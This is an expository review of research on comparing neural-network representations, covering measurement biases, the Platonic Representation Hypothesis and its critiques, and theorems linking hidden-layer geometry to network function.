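Random sets might include combinations that no researcher would choose. When Khaous and Wisniewski kept only sets whose vowels were about as spread out as in real languages, the variation between sets of five fell by about a fifth but was still twice as large as the effect. With larger sets, the standard deviation of the gap fell from 0.144 for five vowels to 0.047 for 12 and 0.023 for 20.

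Using coarser vowel categories also raised scores more for weak representations than for strong ones. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised scores by 0.077 on average, but by 0.123 for the six weakest representations and only 0.028 for the six strongest. The gap between a strong speech model and its untrained versions shrank from 0.317 to 0.224.

The rankings of the representations were more stable than the gaps between them when the researchers changed the vowels or the measure. The table shows the correlation between the rankings before and after each change, using English recordings. The last column leaves out the untrained networks and the image model, which are easy to tell from the rest.

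| Change | All 27 representations | The other 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Another set of 20 vowels | 0.969 | 0.921 |
| Another set of 14 vowels | 0.926 | 0.838 |
| Another set of 5 vowels | 0.539 | 0.313 |
| Procrustes distance instead of RSA | 0.872 | 0.635 |

Researchers using 14 or more vowels would mostly agree on which models were better, even if they disagreed about the size of the differences. With five, the ranking depended heavily on which vowels they picked. This matters because these recordings have only five vowel categories for Spanish and seven for Mandarin.

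The table also shows that the claim in the study's title holds only in some cases. Changing the measure disrupted the ranking of the 16 representations more than changing a set of 14 vowels did. But the choice of vowels affected the size of the gap, and rankings based on very few vowels, more than the choice of measure did.

Rankings of languages were much less reliable. Khaous and Wisniewski ranked the 15 languages by how well the models represented their vowels, and the rankings from two distance formulas correlated at only 0.43. When they ranked the languages by a pretrained model's advantage over spectral features, the correlation was 0.52 after changing the formula and 0.51 after changing the minimum length for including a vowel. In Polish, the only language where spectral features were ahead, raising that minimum from zero to 100 milliseconds reduced their lead from 0.047 to 0.002.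 A claim that a speech model represents one language better than another could therefore depend on a setting that researchers rarely report.

Choosing the best layer introduced another bias, because a model with 25 layers has 25 chances at a high score, while a set of spectral features has one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this advantage accounted for 46 per cent of the reported margin. They found the same problem with three image models on dSprites. One of them, ResNet-50, scored higher than the raw pixels when they used each model's best layer. When they used the same relative depth for all three, the raw pixels scored higher than every model.

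The results on the choice of vowels come only from English, and the researchers did not repeat that experiment with images. These results apply most directly to studies that average many inputs into categories, as neuroscientists often do. Most comparisons of artificial networks don't use such categories, but researchers still have to decide which inputs to include.

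## Whether larger networks converge on one representation, 2024 to 2026

Morcos, Kornblith and their colleagues had found that wide networks trained on the same images resemble one another more than narrow ones do. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the much broader claim that networks trained for different purposes and on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The training data correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that larger networks recover more of the reality behind them.

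### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. A representation that works for many tasks must satisfy more constraints than one that works for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer candidates. A larger network can compute more functions, which makes it more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, and they expect this tendency to be stronger in larger networks, which would keep those networks from using their extra capacity to learn different representations.

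They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world of discrete events, where every picture or text records an event without losing any information. A contrastive learner is a network trained to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from randomly paired ones. Given enough data and a sufficiently smooth world, the inner product of its activations for observations a and b becomes, apart from a constant,

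log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is zero when a and b occur together as often as chance predicts, and log 4 when they do so four times as often. Lossless records of the same events have the same probabilities. A learner trained on pictures and one trained on text would therefore arrive at the same table of inner products.

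Real pictures and captions lose information. Huh and colleagues point out that words cannot fully convey a total solar eclipse, and that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to put in a picture. They suggest that the information two sources share may limit how closely their representations can agree, and that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge at all.

### Counting shared neighbours

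When Huh and colleagues first measured alignment with CKA, they found only a very weak trend. CKA takes every pair of inputs into account, and they doubted that the exact similarity between, say, an orange and Bill Gates was important. They therefore used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which considers only the inputs closest to each one. Let N_X(i) be the k inputs whose activations lie closest to those of input i in one network, and N_Y(i) the same for the other network. The score is

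the average over all i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k,

or the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common.

Networks C and D, which enlarge A's first and second units respectively, show how much k can matter. With k = 1, the nearest neighbours are:

| Input | Nearest in C | Nearest in D |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
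| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

With k = 1, no row matches, so the overlap is 0. With k = 2, the overlap is 1, because each input's two nearest neighbours in both networks are the two inputs that differ from it in one coordinate. Random neighbours would give an average overlap of k/(n − 1) for n inputs, which here is 1/3 for k = 1 and 2/3 for k = 2.

### The evidence from vision and language models

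Huh and colleagues began by evaluating 78 vision models on 19 image-classification tasks, counting a task as solved if a model reached at least 80 per cent of the best model's performance. They then compared each photograph's ten nearest neighbours across models, using a set of 1,000 photographs. Models that solved more tasks had more of these neighbours in common with one another.

The researchers then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the vision models included CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. For each pair of models, they computed the overlap between every layer of one and every layer of the other, and kept the highest value.

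The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP had the highest overlap, as expected from its training on captioned images. In a separate test, longer captions also raised the overlap. But the scores reached only 0.16, so about 1.6 of every ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 of every ten by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the models.

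### How width and depth inflate the scores

Larger models usually have wider layers and more of them. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that greater width or depth can raise a similarity score even if the models' representations are unrelated.

The width bias comes from adding up squared errors. Suppose two layers have d₁ and d₂ units, and all the activations are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The true covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other is zero, but an estimate from n inputs will miss zero by a random amount, whose average square is 1/(n − 1). The numerator of linear CKA adds the squares for all d₁d₂ pairs of units, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel. Their expected total is

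d₁d₂/(n − 1).

After normalisation, two unrelated layers of d independent units have a CKA of about d/(n + d) on n inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for 128 units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096 units. The effect is usually smaller in real layers because their units are correlated. Nearest-neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, regardless of layer width. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01.

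The depth bias comes from reporting only the best pair of layers. Two ten-layer networks have 100 such pairs, and two 100-layer networks have 10,000. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 100 would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

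### Correcting the scores by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues estimate both biases from the networks themselves:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second network's activation matrices, using the same new order for every layer. Each layer keeps its width and geometry, but its rows no longer correspond to the first network's inputs.
3. Recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and again keep the highest.
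4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and choose a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the results exceed.
5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score stays at 1. Step 3 has to repeat the selection of the best pair of layers, because when Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair separately and then took the maximum, deeper networks still scored higher in simulations with no real similarity.

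They applied the method to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images as Huh and colleagues had done. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' ability.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
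| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes result covers only the four DINOv2 models. The correction greatly weakened the trend in the global measures, which use all pairs of inputs, but hardly changed the trend in neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast between video and language models. All 204 model pairs remained significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, so the contrast is in the trend and not in whether the models are similar at all. A correlation of 0.45 is also well above zero, although Gröger and colleagues describe the corrected CKA scores as showing no systematic increase.

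The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis is a proposed weaker replacement for the Platonic hypothesis. It holds that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Part of the evidence about distances came from RBF CKA with a very small bandwidth, whose scores were mostly no higher than chance after correction. That test is weak. With so narrow a kernel, almost every input counts as similar only to itself, so the raw scores were close to 1 and left little room to detect agreement about distances.

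### Searching for neighbours among millions of images

An item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 per cent, which may not be very near. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same 1,024 items but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. Two models might both match a photograph of a car with the only other car in a small collection, but in a large one the vision model might pick a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make.

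The overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA for the ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when k grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1 per cent of items. With a million items, the tendency for better language models to share more neighbours with DINOv2 disappeared at k = 10 but returned for the nearest 1 per cent.

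A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models, so pairs of the same type serve as a control. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. The low scores between vision and language models therefore reflect a difference in how the two types arrange similar items, or in what pictures and captions contain.

Koepke and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving the language models much more detailed captions of ImageNet photographs. Agreement with DINOv2 rose at first but levelled off when captions reached 100 to 250 words. CKA was then 83 to 92 per cent of its level between two vision models, but RSA was only 51 to 58 per cent. They conclude that vision and language models share a coarse arrangement of categories but differ in the finer details. Their results within single categories fit this less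 well, because RSA there reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level between vision models, about the same as when they compared only the category averages.

They also checked whether the original trend had continued across 55 language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the models that outperformed the best one in the original study did not follow the line fitted to the older models. The line predicted the newer models' overlap with DINOv2 less accurately than their average overlap would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. The researchers did not test newer vision models in the same way, so the overlap might not level off if language and vision models improved together.

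### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores exact distances with global measures that depend on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the difference in results could come either from comparing local with global structure or from whether the measure uses exact distances. They therefore used a global measure that ignores exact distances. It is based on each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

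On the same 204 pairs of models, and with the same correction, the tree overlap also rose with model size. You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / t),

where d_X and d_Y are its lengths in the two models after rescaling. A smaller t demands closer agreement. With t = 0.1, for example, lengths that differ by about 10 per cent get a weight of 0.37. At that setting, neighbour overlap kept 39 per cent of its original value and tree overlap 35 per cent. Stricter weights must lower the scores, so the more informative result is that the trend with model size also flattened, for neighbours and trees alike. This is better evidence than the narrow RBF kernel that models agree less about distances than about which inputs are close.

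The evidence for global convergence is weaker. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these links made up about 88 per cent of the tree links shared by vision and language models. The remaining overlap exceeded chance but did not clearly increase with model size. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures agreement about each input's single nearest neighbour.

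Shi and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for why models might agree about neighbours but not distances. They proved, in a simplified setting, that two contrastive learners with different training objectives come to rank all distances in the same order, but the distances themselves stay different however much data the learners receive. Neighbour overlap therefore reaches 1, but CKA does not. The explanation remains tentative because some of their results contradicted the predictions in trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

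### Whether the correction removes too much

The shuffling method can reverse a trend. Shi and colleagues show that linear CKA's average score after shuffling is √(D₁D₂)/(n − 1), where D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of directions the two layers effectively use. This chance level differs from layer to layer, so the highest real score may come from one pair of layers while the threshold depends mainly on another pair with a higher chance level.

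Suppose a small pair of models has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a large pair has a best score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the large pair now appears less similar than the small pair. But if the layers that scored 0.60 had a chance level of 0.20, correcting for those layers alone would have given 0.50.

In the first LLaMA family, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead chose the middle or last layers in advance, the trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. However, their argument does not explain why Gröger and colleagues found that the trend in unbiased CKA disappeared after correction. Unbiased CKA averages zero after shuffling for every pair of layers, so the correction should have changed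 it very little.

### Noise in the captions

The inputs can also affect the trend. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on both the model and its input data, so the models alone are unlikely to explain how well two representations align. Kutlu (2026) measured one effect of the inputs in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*. Two people describing the same picture mention different things, and a language model's activations reflect those choices as well as the scene.

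With several captions per scene, Kutlu could estimate how much of the variation the captions shared. The method separates linear CKA into three factors:

observed CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability.

The corrected value is the CKA that would result from averaging the activations over unlimited captions of each scene. The text reliability is ‖B‖ / ‖B + W/r‖, where B is the covariance of these averages across scenes, W is the covariance of the differences between captions of the same scene, and r is the number of captions used. This reliability approaches 1 as r grows. On 5,000 video clips, estimates from two captions predicted the CKA for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions to within 0.004.

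With single captions and without the correction, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters aligned better with DINOv2 than any of the 7-billion-parameter language models. After correction, it fell behind the Pythia family on the video clips. Within that family, the uncorrected CKA decreased with model size, largely because larger models' activations varied more between captions of the same scene. The effect of size on the corrected CKA depended on the dataset, so removing the noise did not reveal a consistent trend towards convergence. Kutlu tested only linear CKA, and the corrected score still measures agreement with what people tend to write about a scene, which may omit much of what the scene contains.

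### What shared neighbours imply about function

Perfect neighbour overlap between two layers guarantees that a k-nearest-neighbour classifier would give the same answers with either one, because it labels an input by a majority vote among its k closest labelled examples. With an overlap of 0.16, the answers could differ because most of the votes would come from different examples, although those examples might have the same labels.

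Two layers can have perfect overlap and still differ in what a linear readout can compute from them. Suppose one layer places three inputs on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and another places them at the corners of a triangle, with distances of 1 between the first and second, 2 between the second and third, and 2.5 between the first and third. Each input's neighbours are in the same order in both layers. A linear readout with a constant term can produce 1 for the second input and 0 for the others from the triangle, but not from the line, where its output for the second input must lie between its outputs for the other two.

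Networks C and D have identical outputs but share no nearest neighbours at k = 1. Conversely, shared neighbours, like shared distances, do not show how later layers use the activations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that similar internal structure is not enough to establish what two models represent, and suggests analysing the tasks for which the models use that structure.

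Huh and colleagues found that language models that shared more neighbours with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation does not show that the shared neighbours contributed to the higher scores. The newer language models that Koepke and colleagues tested did better on reasoning tests without the increase in overlap that the earlier trend predicted.

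## What similar representations guarantee about function, 2022 to 2026

Shared neighbours give a guarantee for nearest-neighbour classifiers, and since 2022 researchers have proved similar guarantees for linear readouts. Others have proved that a network's function and the geometry of its hidden layer can vary almost independently. These results are compatible because they concern different readouts of the same layer.

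### Readouts that give nearly the same answers

In 2022, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, in *GULP*, defined the distance between two layers by how differently linear readouts behave on them. Their readouts use ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a larger λ discourages large weights. The definition has four steps:

1. Centre each layer's activations and scale them so that their average squared length is 1.
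2. Choose a target, such as the brightness of each image, and fit a ridge readout to each layer with the same λ.
3. Compute the root-mean-square difference between the two readouts' predictions.
4. Take the largest difference over all targets whose mean square is at most 1.

A formula computes the GULP distance from the layers' covariances, without trying every target. It sums the squared differences between predictions over a full set of uncorrelated targets, so the result may be larger than the worst-case difference but never smaller. If the GULP distance is 0.05, the predictions differ by at most 0.05 for any target of the permitted size.

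Comparing networks A and C shows how λ affects the GULP distance. C is A with its first hidden unit ten times as active, so its second unit is weak relative to the first, and a readout needs a large weight to use it. The target is the value of the second input, over the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With λ = 0.01, the readout from A predicts 98 per cent of the target's deviation from its mean, but the readout from C predicts only 50 per cent, and the distance between the networks is 0.48. With λ = 0.0001, large weights are penalised only slightly, and the distance falls to 0.01.

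At λ = 0, GULP is a version of CCA and has the same invariance. For any positive λ, the distance is zero only if the layers match after a rotation or reflection and scaling all units by the same factor. The proven upper bound on the estimation error grows as 1/λ³ and shrinks as 1/√n for n inputs, so halving λ requires 64 times as many inputs to keep the same bound.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the GULP distance on 37 pretrained ImageNet networks. They assigned random numbers as labels to 5,000 images, fitted a ridge readout with penalty λ to each network's activations, and compared the readouts' predictions on 3,000 other images. For each λ they tried, GULP with the same λ ranked the differences between networks' predictions better than CKA, CCA or PWCCA did. Random labels are a fair test of a distance meant for all targets, but they do not establish how well it works for the tasks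 people care about.

Some older measures turn out to have a similar meaning. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, fitted a readout to each layer for the same target and took the inner product of the two lists of predictions. They then averaged over random targets whose values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The result depends on what the readouts penalise:

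- penalising only large weights gives linear CKA, once the average is normalised;
- penalising only large outputs gives the mean squared canonical correlation;
- penalising both gives the readouts used in GULP.

A CKA of 0.8 is therefore exactly an average agreement between readouts, but an average can hide a complete failure. For example, setting C's second unit to zero hardly lowers linear CKA, although no readout can then recover the second input. The targets are also unrealistic, since two nearly identical photographs get unrelated values. Harvey and colleagues give a formula for targets with any pattern of correlations, so a researcher who knows which tasks matter can average over those instead. They also define a worst-case agreement, but it is never above zero when there are more inputs than units, because some targets then cannot be read out from the units.

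For Procrustes distance, the guarantee runs mainly in one direction. If both layers have the same standard size, a Procrustes distance P limits the average squared difference between readouts to

(4P² − P⁴)/R,

where R estimates how many directions the difference between the layers' tables of inner products is spread over. R is at least 2, so a Procrustes distance of 0.2 limits the root-mean-square difference to 0.28. In the other direction, P² is at most √R times that difference. A difference of 0.1 limits P to 0.38 when R is 2, but only to 1.0 when R is 100, and P can never exceed 1.41. Two layers with very different shapes can therefore still support similar readouts on average.

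### Similarity under a given class of maps

GULP and CKA each assume a particular kind of readout. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) lets the researcher choose the class of allowed readouts, such as rotations, all affine maps or neural networks. Usable information is how much a layer improves predictions when the predictor must come from that class.

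Two layers are representationally similar under a class of maps if maps in that class can rebuild each layer from the other without loss. They are functionally similar for a task if each can replace the other without loss when the networks are stitched together. Almudévar and Ortega proved that representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the input. The proof requires the class to be closed under composition, meaning that applying one map in the class after another gives a map that is also in the class.

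If a reader solves a task from layer Y, and a map T rebuilds Y from layer X, then applying T followed by the reader solves the task from X. Closure guarantees that this combination is also permitted. The class of all affine maps is closed. Affine maps with a limit on the size of their weights are not a closed class, because a weight of 1 on C's first unit corresponds to a weight of 10 on A's, which may exceed the limit. GULP can therefore distinguish A from C even though unrestricted linear readers can compute exactly the same outputs from both.

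The converse fails because a task may not need all the information in a layer. One digit classifier might encode the slant of the handwriting while another discards it. Both can classify the digits, but no function can reconstruct the first classifier's layer from the second's.

Almudévar and Ortega tested these relations on 58 image models with 14 different designs, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. They measured representational similarity as the share of one layer's variance that a fitted map could predict from the other, and functional similarity as the stitched model's accuracy divided by the receiving model's original accuracy. For each measure, they kept the lower of the scores from the two directions. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability of a functional score above 0.95 also approached 1, whether the allowed maps were rotations, rotations with a common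 scale, or all affine maps. But many pairs of layers had high functional similarity and low representational similarity.

The researchers trained the stitching maps on the task, so some of those high functional scores may come from maps that "hack" the receiver. The proof also covers only perfect reconstruction. Setting C's second unit to zero removes the second input, yet the layer still predicts 99 per cent of the variance in the original.

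Functional similarity also depends on the task. If two layers are functionally similar for a detailed task, they must also be similar for any coarser version of it, because predictions of the detailed categories can be merged into broader ones. On CIFAR-100, stitching scores for the 20 broad categories were almost always at least as high as those for the 100 detailed ones. The rare exceptions occurred where scores were already near the maximum, and the researchers attributed them to imperfect training of the stitching maps.

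### One function with many hidden geometries

These guarantees start from similar layers and draw conclusions about readouts. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, started from the function and worked out which hidden layers it allows. They studied a network with two layers of weights and no activation function,

h = W₁x, then y = W₂h,

because its best solutions can be described completely. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, preserves the output because the two changes cancel. The hidden activations, however, change from h to Qh. The inner product between two inputs' activations changes from hᵢ·hⱼ to (Qhᵢ)·(Qhⱼ), which is the same for all activation patterns only if Q is a rotation or reflection.

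Without its ReLUs, network A is a network of this kind, with h = (x₁, x₂) and outgoing weights of 2 and 3. Let Q add the second hidden unit's activation to the first. The hidden layer becomes (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and the outgoing weights become 2 and 1. The output is still

2(x₁ + x₂) + x₂ = 2x₁ + 3x₂.

The activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1) were perpendicular before the change. They are now (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart.

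These changes of Q do not produce every solution, because a network may also carry information that the task does not need, or respond to directions absent from the training inputs. Braun and colleagues described all solutions with the lowest possible training error and identified four types. In the table, the columns of X are the training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

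| Type of solution | Further requirement | Similarity matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | None | Almost free |
| Least-squares | Smallest ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | Smallest ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | Smallest ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

The similarity matrix is the table of inner products that CKA uses, before centring. In the first two types, Q and any unneeded information can change this matrix almost arbitrarily. The researchers demonstrated this with a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy. They arranged the items' hidden activations into the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs.

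The last two types allow only rotations and reflections of the hidden layer, which leave the matrix unchanged. The minimum-representation-norm matrix reflected the hierarchy, while the minimum-weight-norm matrix combined the hierarchy with the input encoding. For A's function, the minimum-weight-norm solution needs only one hidden direction. Its activations for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) lie on a line, and their distances from zero have the same 2:3:5 ratio as the outputs. The sum of the squared weights falls from 15 to about 7.2.

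Comparisons between networks can depend more on the type of solution than on the function they compute. When Braun and colleagues moved networks at random through the sets of general or least-squares solutions, the RSA scores between networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Scores between two minimum-norm solutions stayed constant. But a minimum-weight-norm network and a minimum-representation-norm network did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function.

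Linear regression between activations could also give a misleading measure of functional similarity. A least-squares network's activations often predicted those of a minimum-norm network with a different function, because the least-squares activations carried more information about the inputs. Predicting the least-squares activations from the minimum-norm ones often failed, even when the two networks had the same function.

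### Why noise in the weights matters

If networks with very different hidden layers can compute the same function, something other than the function must explain why trained networks often resemble one another. One possible explanation is robustness to noise. Braun and colleagues proved that adding independent random noise to the inputs increases the expected error by an amount proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖². This amount depends only on the function, so robustness to input noise favours least-squares solutions but does not constrain the hidden layer. Good performance on a second dataset does not constrain it either.

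Noise in the weights has a different effect. Errors in W₂ reach the output multiplied by the hidden activations, and errors in W₁ pass through W₂. With suitably scaled noise, the extra error is proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the quantity that a minimum-representation-norm solution minimises. On the input (1, 1), for example, independent errors of typical size 0.01 in the outgoing weights change A's output by about 0.014 and C's by about 0.10, roughly seven times as much.

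The proofs cover linear networks, so the researchers also trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, using eight random starts. They altered each network in four ways that left its outputs on the original images unchanged:

- rescaling hidden units;
- adding units with outgoing weights of zero;
- duplicating units and dividing the outgoing weights between the copies;
- changing incoming weights for input directions that never occur in the data.

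Noise in the inputs harmed only the last group. Noise in the weights harmed the other three groups more than it harmed the original networks, although the networks with duplicated units resisted it better than the rest because some of the noise averaged out. In a separate test, the researchers reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training example.

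Gradient descent often favours solutions with small weights, especially when training starts from small weights. Two trained networks may therefore have similar hidden layers partly because their training shared this tendency. The similarity would be real, but the function they compute would not by itself require it.

### What a network could compute and what it computes

The readout guarantees and the linear-network results are consistent because they concern different readouts. GULP, CKA and the usable-information account let a researcher fit new readouts to the recorded activations, and their calculations don't use the network's own outgoing weights. Changing A's second outgoing weight from 3 to −3 therefore changes the outputs but leaves the GULP and Procrustes distances at 0 and CKA at 1.

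Equal hidden geometry guarantees that the same answers could be computed from both layers with equally large readout weights. It does not guarantee that the two networks compute the same answers, because their later layers can differ. Networks with different hidden geometry can also compute the same function. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ changes how large a readout's weights must be to produce a given answer, but a compensating change to the network's own readout keeps its output the same.

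Such a Q does not change the CCA score, but the score can fall when one network carries information that the other has discarded, even if both networks give the same outputs.

### Nearly equal outputs from dissimilar layers

In classifiers and language models, the final layer often restricts the last hidden layer much more than these linear examples suggest. Such a model gives label y for input x the probability

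p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the last hidden activation pattern, g(y) is the list of outgoing weights for label y, and the sum runs over all labels y′. If two models of the same width assign exactly the same probabilities, an invertible linear map must relate their values of f. This result requires the activations and the outgoing weights to vary in every direction of the layer, which takes more labels than dimensions. Language models usually have enough, since GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens and its layers have on the order of a thousand units.

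In 2025, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues asked in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* whether the result still holds when the probabilities are only nearly equal. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/p′) over labels, weighted by p, where p and p′ are a label's probabilities under the first and second models. They proved that the hidden activations can be far from any linear match even when the KL divergence is arbitrarily small.

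The construction clusters each label's activations in the direction of that label's outgoing weights. A second model has the same clusters but assigns them to the labels in a different order. Lengthening the outgoing weights makes both models more certain of the same answer without moving the clusters.

Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.9998 to "truck", 0.00019 to "automobile" and 0.00001 to "horse" for a picture of a truck, and a second model swaps the last two. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.0005, although their probabilities for each wrong label differ by a factor of 19. Those small probabilities indicate which clusters are next to each other.

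A simulation with longer and longer outgoing weights gave these results:

| Length of outgoing weights | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation | Log-likelihood variance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 1.3169 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 1.3178 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

The last column is a new distance that Nielsen and colleagues designed to restore the link. It compares log-probabilities, so a factor of 19 counts as much between two tiny probabilities as between two large ones. For each label, it divides each model's log-probabilities by their typical variation across inputs relative to a reference label, then measures how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies. It repeats the comparison with inputs and labels swapped and uses the largest result, along with smaller terms that make it a true distance.

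If this distance is at most ε and the layer has M dimensions, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε. The dissimilarity depends on both the hidden activations and the outgoing weights, and it is zero when an appropriate linear map relates both. Because a value of 1 means no similarity, the bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for a two-dimensional layer and about 0.00065 for a layer with 768 dimensions.

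The researchers found a natural example of rearranged clusters in two CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional final hidden layers. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, larger than any in the table. So equally good classifiers can have dissimilar layers, but the evidence that this can also happen when their outputs are nearly equal comes from the proof and the simulation.

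In a simple task with points on a plane, wider networks were closer to each other under the new distance and had more similar representations. The bound was too loose to fully explain this trend, and it was uninformative for the CIFAR-10 networks. The theory also covers only the last hidden layer, and image classifiers often don't meet its condition on the number of labels.

### Hard tasks and networks without spare units

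Networks that solve a hard enough task might still need similar hidden layers. Philosopher Rosa Cao and neuroscientist Daniel Yamins called this idea contravariance in 2024, because the number of possible solutions falls as the difficulty rises. Yamins and Nayebi turned it into a set of theorems, including the one showing that linear matches at two successive layers imply matching units.

They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units in a layer whose ReLUs must act nonlinearly to keep the loss below a chosen level. If the task needs m such units and the layer has d, at least m/d of the units must match. A task that needs 600 of 1,000 units therefore guarantees that at least 60 per cent of them match. Network A has no such units on its usual inputs, because the weighted inputs to its ReLUs never fall below zero, so the ReLUs change nothing.

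A second theorem, called zippering, works backwards from the last layer. It assumes that an exact linear map relates the two networks at that layer. Each network computes the layer from weighted sums of the units in the previous layer. If no unit is redundant, two such sums can be equal only if they use the same units, apart from exceptional settings of the weights. The previous layer must therefore match too, and the same argument applies to the one before it.

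The theorem has three demanding assumptions:

- the networks must be minimal, with no redundant units in the layers compared;
- their last layers must match up to a linear map, which is more than performing equally well;
- training must not favour the exceptional settings, which make up a vanishingly small share of all possible weights.

The two results do not conflict, because Braun and colleagues' networks have duplicated or unused units and so fail the first condition, minimality. Minimality removes much of a hidden layer's freedom to vary. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large networks may use a moderate or high share of their units, since adding capacity still improves language models, but they have not measured this share. The second condition is hard to meet because, as Nielsen and colleagues show by construction, a tiny KL divergence does not ensure a close linear match.

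An approximate version of zippering allows a small mismatch at the last layer. The error can grow at each step backwards, by factors that the researchers have not calculated for real networks. If the mismatch could double at each of ten layers, the bound on the squared error would grow about a million times, and the guarantee would be useless unless the last layers matched extremely closely.

Some evidence fits the theory. In image classifiers trained from different initializations, a linear map nearly matched corresponding layers just before each ReLU, but matched them less well just after it. In transformers, the theory predicts matching units in the attention and feedforward parts. For the residual stream, the running total to which those parts add their results, it predicts only that a linear map relates one model's stream to the other's.

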